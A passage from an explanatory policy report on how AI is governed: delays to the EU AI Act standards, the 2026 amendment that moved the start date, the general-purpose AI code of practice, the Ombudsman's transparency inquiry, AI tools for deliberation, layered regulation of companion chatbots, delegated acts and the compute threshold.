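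Skipping the vote saves only about eight weeks. Postponing the comments probably saves more time but does more harm to legitimacy. Suppose a disability organisation points out during the enquiry that a test for bias leaves out people with speech impairments. Under the normal process, the working group has to consider the point before the final vote. Under the shortcut, the first edition could be published before the group considered the point, and companies could rely on it until a new edition replaced it.

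CEN and CENELEC defended the package as a balance between timely delivery and "inclusiveness, transparency, and consensus". They said they had consulted institutional partners and the organisations that EU law recognises as representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. Every draft would still go to the working groups and then to an enquiry open to all, and the measures were temporary. These are real safeguards, but the groups consulted may not have agreed to the measures, and experts have less influence when they comment on a nearly finished text than when they write it.

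Their statement does not name any critics. The most detailed public objections to how the committee works come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. In July 2025, three months before the boards met, it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. A smaller drafting group makes both complaints more pressing because each member has more influence over the text.

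The committee appears to have made little use of the power to skip votes, at least at first. According to Danish Standards, the quality management standard went through a formal vote, and the computer vision standard was heading for another vote once the committee had worked through the comments. The timetable also remained tight. A 12-week enquiry that opened in September 2026 would end in late November or December, so the standards on bias and data quality could meet the target only if publication followed almost immediately.

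### How lawmakers moved the start date

The Commission responded to the delay on 19 November 2025 by proposing to amend the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Once the Commission confirmed that these were adequate, the rules would apply six months later to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and twelve months later to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. Without that confirmation, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

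Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the link to readiness and kept the two final dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the result as fixed delays in place of a "readiness-linked stop-the-clock mechanism". The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products.

Linking the law to the standards spares companies from having to comply before they know how, but leaves them unsure when their duties will start. It also gives anyone who would benefit from a delay a reason to prolong the drafting. Some of the companies that the rules would bind take part in that drafting, though there is no evidence that any of them stalled. A fixed date removes both problems, but the standards may be late again. In the recitals that explain the amending law, lawmakers said the Commission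 should ensure that supporting measures are ready "in due time", but the original timetable had also relied on such measures being ready on time.

In the same recitals, the European Parliament and Council also blamed the postponement on member states' delays in setting up the authorities that supervise the Act and the arrangements for assessing AI systems. The August 2026 date might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

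The European Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU on 29 June, according to a footnote in the law. The Council's announcement of its final approval, *Artificial Intelligence*, also gives 29 June, but the Parliament's briefing gives 29 May, a month too early. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun.

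A company preparing for August 2026 therefore could not be sure until the last week of July that it had more time. The amendment was still quick for EU legislation, taking 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would make about 13 flagship releases in that time. The speed also left less time for consultation. The Council of the EU dates its announcement of a deal with Parliament to 6 May. The Committee of the Regions, which advises on EU laws on behalf of local and regional governments, gave its opinion the next day.

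The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to bring stand-alone high-risk systems under an exemption. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start, unless its design later changes significantly. The amending law clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before 2 December 2027 can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave the design unchanged. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for software that is updated often, but that depends on which changes count as significant.

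In the same amendment, lawmakers moved quickly on one new problem. They banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. They justified the ban by the spread of "nudification" apps since they had adopted the Act. They could decide whether software should undress people without their consent before any standard was ready, because the answer is unlikely to change as the technology does. What counts as an adequate safeguard is more likely to change. The law requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for systems that are not meant to produce such images but foreseeably could, and the recitals refer to the state of the art.

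### Common specifications, the fallback nobody used

If a standard is late or inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as companies that follow a standard. In principle this is faster, because the Commission does not need a consensus among national standards bodies.

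In February 2026, long after both deadlines, the European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications "at this stage". It said it valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It might issue guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

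That reasoning gives weight to the committee's broader participation, but it also takes pressure off the committee. A threat to write the rules elsewhere has little force if the Commission will consider doing so only after the committee has finished. The Commission may also have had practical reasons. Reviewing the drafts in February 2025 took about a dozen officials, and writing a full set of specifications would have taken far more work.

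EU lawmakers are still interested in common specifications. In June 2026, negotiators agreed on separate legislation that deals with common specifications under a range of other product laws, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026).

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The EU used a code of practice for these models instead of waiting for standards.

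The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. They included model developers, other companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, who led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each, and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

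The code took just over nine months. It was finished about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act, but 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. CEN and CENELEC needed 41 months for their first standard. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards bodies, because they had to cover many more kinds of system in much finer detail.

The procedures differed mainly in who had the final say. In JTC 21, experts look for consensus and national bodies vote. For the code, a broad range of participants commented, but the chairs decided what to change. The chairs could therefore settle a dispute between, say, a publisher and a model developer without either side's agreement. They also held separate workshops with model developers, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access.

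The code was faster to produce than a harmonised standard, but it gives developers less legal protection. They can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but the Act grants a presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards and common specifications. National bodies did not vote on the code, it was not cited in the Official Journal, and signing it is voluntary. Meta refused to sign but must still meet its duties under the Act.

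The Commission and a board of member state representatives assessed the code as adequate. The Act had also allowed the Commission to approve codes by an implementing act, a more formal legal decision. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in 2026, reasoning that codes do not need formal approval because they have limited legal effect and, in particular, give no presumption of conformity.

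Under the Act, providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. But according to the European Parliament's briefing, by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was presenting the code as a practical tool comparable to them. If a standard requested at the end of 2026 took as long as EN 18286 did, it would be ready in mid-2030. The code, which has weaker legal standing than a harmonised standard, will therefore probably govern the fastest-changing models for years.

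### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She opened her inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, have consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

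Corporate Europe Observatory based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The group argued that the drafting of these standards should therefore be open too.

The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, agendas and minutes fall outside the 2024 judgment. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards. Under the two bodies' code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what without consent. As a result, people can comment on a draft during the enquiry but cannot find out who proposed a clause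 or what the working group rejected.

The Commission disputed the claim that industry dominates. A survey by the committee's inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because the Commission has no official statistics, the membership list leaves out professional affiliations, and "independents" could include the consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know about. Leadership positions are better evidence that other interests have some influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation chairs the inclusiveness group.

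The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which bar conflicts of interest, because those rules would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing which experts work for them.

A slow process may also weaken legitimacy by making it harder for some groups to take part. According to the reply, the publicly funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment named the length of the process, and the cost of taking part for so long, among their main difficulties. EU grants help, averaging about €1.37 million a year for the consumer group and €366,000 for the trade unions, but they cover every kind of standard, not only those for AI. A large company can keep an engineer on a committee for four years much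 more easily than a consumer group can, so a shorter process could make participation more equal.

In April 2026, Anjinho asked for another meeting with the Commission. She noted in her letter (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026) that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

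The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures central to how EU law works in practice. She made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to press the standards bodies for more openness.

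The Ombudsman's finding clears the Commission but does not judge CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside her remit. Her suggestions are not binding. The inquiry ended 16 months after the complaint, when EN 18286 had already been published, so any new openness can only affect later editions and the standards still in development.

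## Can deliberation be made faster and stay legitimate?

Parts of deliberation can be made faster and stay legitimate. A permanent assembly saves organisers from starting afresh with every question, and software can summarise thousands of opinions in minutes. Some researchers would also have AI systems predict what the public would approve, which would save participants' time as well as organisers'. Saving participants' time is the hardest to reconcile with legitimacy, because people accept decisions partly because they took part in them. None of these methods obliges a minister or a legislature to act sooner on the result.

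### What the time buys

Organisers spend part of the time finding people who would not normally volunteer. Kübler and Rochat report in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* that initial response rates to invitations are usually well below 10%. Organisers try to correct for this when selecting from those who respond, but educated and politically active people usually remain overrepresented. A panel assembled in a week would probably lean even further towards people who already follow the subject and are free at short notice.

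Shorter meetings might attract some of the others, but the evidence is mixed. In one US experiment that Kübler and Rochat review, people were about as willing to attend for a day as for an hour, and a $25 payment made them more willing. In another, on participatory budgeting, longer meetings put people off. *Citizens' preferences for urban planning participation processes* (2026) recommends a short, individual process for reaching "passive" citizens. That would bring in people an assembly misses, but they would never have to answer anyone who disagreed with them.

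People outside the deliberation need time too. A disability organisation that hears of a consultation the day before it closes cannot ask its members what they think.

During deliberation, members need time to give reasons and test them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed during a discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were new. So a chatbot that gave members more arguments in less time might not change more minds.

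*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) provides the best evidence on the length of deliberation. It compares 22 panels, which had 427 participants in total, using an index that measures whether pairs of members who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about what to do. The index rises as a group develops a shared understanding of which reasons count for which options. On average it rose by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect, but the rise was statistically significant in only 14 panels, and in one panel the index fell significantly.

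Veri and Niemeyer then looked for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure. A process is "short" here if it lasted less than three days.

| Members | Conditions | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens | Simple issue, large influence on the decision | Strong improvement |
| Ordinary citizens | Long process, group-building, no vote, little influence | Strong improvement |
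| People with a direct stake | Large influence on the decision | Weak, absent or negative |
| Either | Short process, no group-building, a vote, little influence | Weak, absent or negative |

Group-building means activities at the start in which members get to know each other and agree on how they will work together. In the long panels, extra days helped only when combined with group-building. Length did not matter in the first combination, which included a panel on a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. A short process can therefore work for a simple question if the members have real influence. In Valsamoggia, Italy, by contrast, an improvised vote at a short event pushed participants into fixed positions. No panel in the sample combined group-building with a vote, so the comparison cannot show whether a vote does harm after good preparation.

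In a Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 Americans assess a ballot measure for other voters. Organisers cut the reviews from five days to about three and a half in 2014, mainly to save money. Members of the longer panels reported that their opinions had moved by 1.42 points on a five-point scale, against 1.12 points in the shorter ones, and were more confident that they had learned enough to decide. But the longer panels all took place in Oregon in 2010 and 2012, so these differences may come from the place or the topics rather than the length.

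The wider public doesn't seem to want long processes for their own sake. In *How citizens evaluate participatory processes* (Christensen, 2020), 1,050 Finns evaluated hypothetical processes with varying features. They wanted transparency, face-to-face discussion and expert advice on complicated issues, but not too many meetings. They also wanted the process to advise politicians rather than bind them.

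People still expect politicians to follow a citizens' panel's advice. In *Scaling up*, Germann (2022) gave people scenarios in which the final decision always went against the policy they had said they preferred. In some scenarios a citizens' panel had deliberated first, and the decision either followed its recommendation or did not. The panel made people see the decision as more legitimate only when the decision followed the recommendation, and this effect came mainly from people with little trust in politics. The scenarios were imaginary, so participants had no real stake in the outcome, but the experiment does test whether the losing side accepts a decision.

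### Standing assemblies in Ostbelgien and Paris

A standing body already has a mandate, a budget, staff and a selection procedure, which are most of what a one-off assembly must arrange before it can meet.

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies by law in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, chooses the questions. For each question, a new lottery selects an assembly of 25 to 50 residents, who hear evidence and write recommendations. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them, and the council monitors what happens next. The first three assemblies dealt with nursing care, inclusive education and affordable housing.

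The division of labour suits a fast-moving subject. The council can put a question about AI on the agenda as soon as it becomes pressing, and the people who answer it are not career insiders. But Ostbelgien has only about 80,000 inhabitants, and a national version would need more staff and attract far more lobbying. Permanent staff also gain influence because they help choose the witnesses for each assembly.

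Paris wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its city council's rules in 2021. In July 2024 the council adopted a Citizen Bill on Homelessness, which the assembly had drafted during its 2023–24 cycle. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, calls this the first time a major political body had directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. Its essay on Paris is by Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies. She describes how the process worked but does not measure how much time making the assembly permanent saved.

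AI companies have also started to take part in recurring consultations. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs an Industry-Wide Forum in which members of the public discuss AI agents, with Meta among the companies involved. Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the lab, announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider range of topics. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, has joined the forum and runs its own rounds of public input, called Global Dialogues. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that CIP works quickly because companies are already deploying agents and so are settling many of the questions by default.

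These arrangements save set-up time, but the companies keep most of the control. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* objects that AI labs set the agenda for the consultations they run and are not bound by the results. It also criticises digital-only formats and narrow samples. A company may get a result before its next release, but the public has little reason to treat that result as a decision when the company chose the question and can ignore the answer.

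A university can also consult people quickly about a law. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to deliberate on proposals in Colorado's AI act, and compared them with control groups. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI. New chatbot releases were therefore unlikely to make the deliberation outdated.

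### Polis and the Habermas Machine

Polis is a website that shows where a large group of people agree and disagree. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements, but cannot reply to them. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then places participants on a map, with those who voted alike near each other, and divides them into opinion groups.

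To find common ground, Polis multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement:

C(s) = p₁(s) × p₂(s) × … × p_k(s),

where p₁(s) is the share of the first group that agrees with statement s, and k is the number of groups. Suppose that one group has 80 members and another has 20. A statement that 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller group support has 74% support overall, but scores only 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36. The formula therefore favours statements that appeal to both sides over statements that appeal only to the majority.

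Polis can process thousands of votes almost at once, but nobody using it has to give reasons or listen to anyone else's. McKinney and Chwalisz, in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025), therefore classify it as closer to opinion-mapping than to deliberation when organisers use it on its own. They still consider it useful for setting an assembly's agenda or gathering views from people outside it.

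The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a small group might endorse. It works in four steps:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one that does best across the predicted rankings.
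4. Members criticise that draft, and the system uses their critiques to write and select a revised version.

DeepMind ran its main tests in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. The tests involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness, and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements.

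That is a fairly narrow win, and the models were far weaker than today's. A bigger advantage is that software can serve any number of groups at once. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by researchers from the original team, likewise argues that the machine's main promise is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable" deliberation, not superhuman mediation.

The same paper shows the value of the slowest step. Members approved more strongly of statements revised after their critiques, even when the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort the members had put in. But the revised statements tended to give minority opinions more weight than their numbers justified, while the first drafts had weighted majority and minority opinions proportionally. An organiser who dropped the critiques would save time and keep the proportions, but fewer people would like the final statement.

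Some people may not join if they know AI is involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The researchers did not show them any AI-written statements, so good results might persuade some of them. Until then, a method meant to widen participation could deter the people whose objections an assembly on AI most needs to hear.

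Critics also question whether the machine has the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus. A group might learn more from a clear account of why it is split than from a statement that most members can tolerate. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers' choices of training data, target and voting method all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

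Those choices matter more when the subject is AI. If a panel on AI regulation relied on a developer's model to summarise its views, it would depend on a company with an interest in the outcome. An unannounced update halfway through could also change how the model summarised the same opinions. Organisers can reduce both risks by fixing the model version, publishing the instructions they give it and letting members reject its drafts.

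The software shortens the mediator's work but not the members'. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people using these systems must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, so it proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

### Predicting what people would approve

Generative social choice, a method developed by Sara Fish and colleagues, already replaces some participation with prediction. It is designed to represent a large group's opinions in a short list of statements. Participants first describe their views in their own words. A language model then estimates how much each person would agree with statements they haven't seen, and writes new statements to suit particular groups of participants.

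If 100 people are to have five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. The program looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate highly, adds it to the list, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. If the model's estimates are accurate, the method mathematically guarantees that no 20 people would all rate a missing statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. A minority of 20 with a distinct view therefore gets its own statement, which it might not get under a simple majority vote.

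*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI regulator that responds quickly by predicting what the population it represents would approve, a bolder use of prediction than summarising what people have said. The paper describes this as only part of a solution, because agents that extrapolate from people's earlier preferences are not accountable to them, and because the method assumes that preferences stay the same as circumstances change.

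Edelman and colleagues would instead give AI representatives a structured record of what people value and why. If a company's AI system were planning infrastructure that affected millions of people, these representatives might negotiate limits on it in real time. They would have to give reasons that people could audit, and the process would need protection against manipulation.

Such a record could be a "moral graph". To build one, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone might first say that the Bible forbids abortion, but on reflection care most about whether she can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The graph combines these judgements to identify the values the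 group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for the interviews, but everyone in the sample had taken part, so it does not show that people would accept a decision that an AI agent later derived from the graph without asking them.

Predicting that people would consent does not replace asking them. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to systems that use people's data without their permission to simulate their opinions. Barry and colleagues argue that democracy is also meant to give people power and develop their abilities, so a good policy cannot make up for leaving them out. A forecast based on what people think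 today may also miss what they would conclude after hearing the evidence and deliberating.

Defenders of AI representatives can reply that no large society asks everyone about everything. Members of parliament also act for people who have not agreed to their particular conclusions, as did the 99 citizens in Ireland's assembly on abortion. Surgeons operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and waiting would be dangerous, relying on what the patient would have wanted. An AI representative could respond within minutes and publish its reasoning more fully than most politicians do.

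The reply justifies less than it seems to. Voters can remove a politician, and residents can see that an assembly's members are people like themselves who had an equal chance of selection. An AI representative has neither kind of authority unless people grant it. The surgeon's exception also ends when the patient wakes up. By the same reasoning, a prediction might justify an urgent, reversible step until people can decide for themselves, but not a permanent rule.

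Accuracy is a separate problem. Suppose 55% of the public favour a rule. If a model misjudges a tenth of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents, it will predict 54% support, because the errors nearly cancel out. If it misjudges a fifth of the supporters and none of the opponents, it will predict 44% and reverse the result. Only a check against real people's answers can show which kind of error the model makes. This check is hardest when a new AI capability raises questions that nobody has yet asked the public, which is also when a fast answer is most tempting.

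Prediction is easier to defend when people judge the result. The Habermas Machine predicts members' rankings to choose a draft, but the members then read and criticise it. An assembly could use predictions in the same way to narrow 200 proposals to 20, as long as members could bring back any the software had dropped.

### The wait after the recommendations

Ireland's assembly on abortion reported 18 months before services began. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would make about 28 flagship releases in that time. Governments can shorten this delay by giving the work priority, but a faster mediator would not shorten it.

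AI may help a little with peripheral tasks. McKinney and Chwalisz describe DemocracyNext's plan for an assistant that would help organisers prepare documents such as invitations and procurement paperwork. They also think AI could help members write recommendations that officials find easier to carry out. But they don't expect AI to replace the conversations that persuade politicians from several parties to commit to acting on the result.

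Paris tried to deal with the problem by involving officials before the recommendations were final. Assembly members, politicians and civil servants held three meetings to turn 43 initial ideas into the 20 measures of the homelessness bill. They worked out what the city was already doing, which ideas they could combine and what each would require. Opposition parties were invited to every plenary session. The city also committed to reviewing progress after a year.

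This avoids the usual sequence, in which citizens submit a report, wait months for a reply and then watch civil servants rewrite their proposals. But it also lets officials weaken an inconvenient idea before the public has seen it. Publishing the original 43 ideas alongside the final 20 measures, with a reason for each change, would make such weakening easier to detect. As a safeguard, the Paris members voted on the finished bill before it went to the city council, and they approved it unanimously.

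## Which decisions need slow deliberation, and which can be delegated?

Slow deliberation suits decisions about what a rule is for, how much risk people should have to bear, and what officials may never do. A legislature can let an agency choose tests and thresholds over months, and let specialists check each new model within days. These decisions are hard to separate cleanly, because a technical choice often determines who gets hurt. Delegation can also fail badly if the agency or the specialists depend on the company they are supposed to check.

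### Three layers, and companion chatbots as an example

A citizens' assembly could be a good body to decide in advance what officials may do when, for example, a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice. It could also judge afterwards whether they had kept within those limits. But it would be a poor body to investigate why the chatbot gave the advice, because that work is urgent and technical, and some of the evidence, such as a trick for getting round the safeguards, may be unsafe to share with a hundred people.

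Companion chatbots show how decisions might be divided between slow deliberation and delegation. Many teenagers use these programs, which act as a friend or partner, remember what the user has told them and try to keep the conversation going.

| Layer | Who decides | Typical pace | Questions about companion chatbots for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims, acceptable risk and limits | Citizens' assembly and legislature | A year or more | May under-16s use them? Which harms are intolerable? How much privacy should adults give up for age checks? |
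| Thresholds and tests | Agency | Months | What counts as encouraging dependence? How many failures are too many? |
| Application | Inspectors or licensed testers | Days or weeks | Does this version pass? If not, what must the company fix? |

Suppose an assembly spends nine months deliberating about teenagers and companion chatbots. It concludes that teenagers may use them, that no company may design one to discourage a child from seeing friends or family, and that missing a sign of suicidal intent is much worse than raising a false alarm. None of these conclusions is about a particular model, so most of them would still apply after nine months of new releases.

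An agency then writes a few thousand simulated conversations and sets a maximum failure rate. It replaces the conversations when models start to recognise them. Testers run the current set on every version, including any the company has changed without renaming. After a year, the assembly, or a new one, examines the record and judges whether the agency served the aims it was given.

Lawmakers often mix the layers. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. If research showed that an hourly reminder worked much better, the legislature would have to amend the law to require one. The law also requires "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts, so the methods can improve without new legislation, but it leaves the choice of methods to companies.

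### Value choices hidden in technical detail

Critics of this kind of layering argue that nobody can separate values from technique. They are partly right, as a hypothetical but realistic calculation shows.

Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot in a day and 100 of them show signs of suicidal intent. On a sensitive setting, the chatbot's detector catches 95 of the 100 but wrongly flags 5% of the other teenagers, about 5,000. On a less sensitive setting, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 0.5%, about 500. The sensitive setting catches 15 more teenagers at risk but raises about 4,500 more false alarms, or about 300 for each additional teenager caught.

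Whether that is worth it depends on what an alarm does. Few people would mind if the chatbot only displayed a helpline number, but if it alerts parents, a false alarm could out a gay teenager to a hostile family. An engineer who picks the setting is deciding how to weigh these harms, perhaps without noticing.

Regulators have mostly left such choices to whoever writes the technical details. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for AI regulation defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets it. For example, the EU left a question about fairness to the technical committee writing its harmonised standards on bias, as described earlier.

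This objection does not rule out layering, because every technical choice affects somebody, and an assembly that reviewed all of them would never finish. But to meet the objection, the slow body has to say more than "protect children". It could state roughly how many false alarms of each kind it would accept to reach one more child at risk. The agency could then pick the setting, publish the errors it expects and who will suffer them, and send the question back if no available detector comes close to those limits.

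### Delegated acts in the EU

EU law already has a version of this division. Legislators can let the Commission change parts of a law through a delegated act, but the EU treaties limit this power to "non-essential" elements. The law that grants the power must also define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration.

The EU AI Act's *Chapter XI* sets out the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission consults experts named by the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Each then has three months to block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. Either can extend the period by another three months. The act takes effect if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they won't object.

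Most of these powers, including the one over computing-power thresholds, run for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of them at least nine months before the five years end. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either institution can revoke a power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

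At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would make about five flagship releases during the objection period alone, or nine if it were extended. A delegated act therefore saves less time than it appears to over an ordinary amendment, which took 250 days in 2026. It is easier mainly because Parliament and the Council only have to refrain from objecting, whereas they must agree on an amendment.

The limits on a delegated power can be tight. The Commission may add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems, but only within eight areas that the legislators chose, such as education and employment. Companionship is not one of them, so only the legislators could decide to treat companion chatbots as high-risk in their own right.

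### Why the computing-power threshold aged

The Commission's most closely watched delegated power is over the training-compute threshold in *Article 51* of the EU AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, or basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art.

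The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it would brief governments in September 2025 on plans for an update. An internal note made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Experts and governments had urged a change, but the Commission had still not committed to one in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵ after the July amendments.

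The threshold now covers models that few people worry about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded it in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They thought a compute threshold worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

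It can also miss models that matter, because it does not count inference, the computing a model does when it answers, which can make up for less training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the trade-off, which can be written as

E = log₁₀(C) + 0.7 × log₁₀(m),

where C is the training compute, m is the factor by which someone multiplies the computing power used for each answer, and E is the effective scale in powers of ten. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference, E is 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, so the model performs almost like one trained with 10²⁷. By the same rule, 27 times the usual inference would be enough to match a model at the threshold.

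Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, and many methods stop improving after a point. A law also can't simply adopt the formula, because the result would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model. The same model could run a companion chatbot that answers teenagers in two seconds and a research tool that reasons for two hours.

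Training methods have changed too. With distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and obtains much of its ability cheaply. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, expects such methods to make the threshold a poor proxy for risk. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the main threshold schemes in the EU, the US and the UK all ignored inference. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add monitoring of models in use. Such monitoring would create privacy problems, which would be severe if officials had to monitor what children tell a chatbot.

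Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can get the same capability with less training. Erben and colleagues point out that limited staff is a reason to raise it, and so is society learning to cope with what models of a given ability can do. The right figure depends on whether the EU wants early notice of the most advanced models or oversight of every model above a certain ability. The legislators did not settle this when they delegated the choice of threshold. France and Germany had another reason to want a higher threshold, which was to reduce the burden on their own companies.

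The Commission can also designate individual models that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Even so, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because a number gives companies and officials a definite line.

### Loper Bright and the limits on US agencies

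American agencies also depend on powers that a legislature gives them, and since June 2024 they have had less freedom to interpret those powers. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they treat its meaning as fixed from the day it passed.

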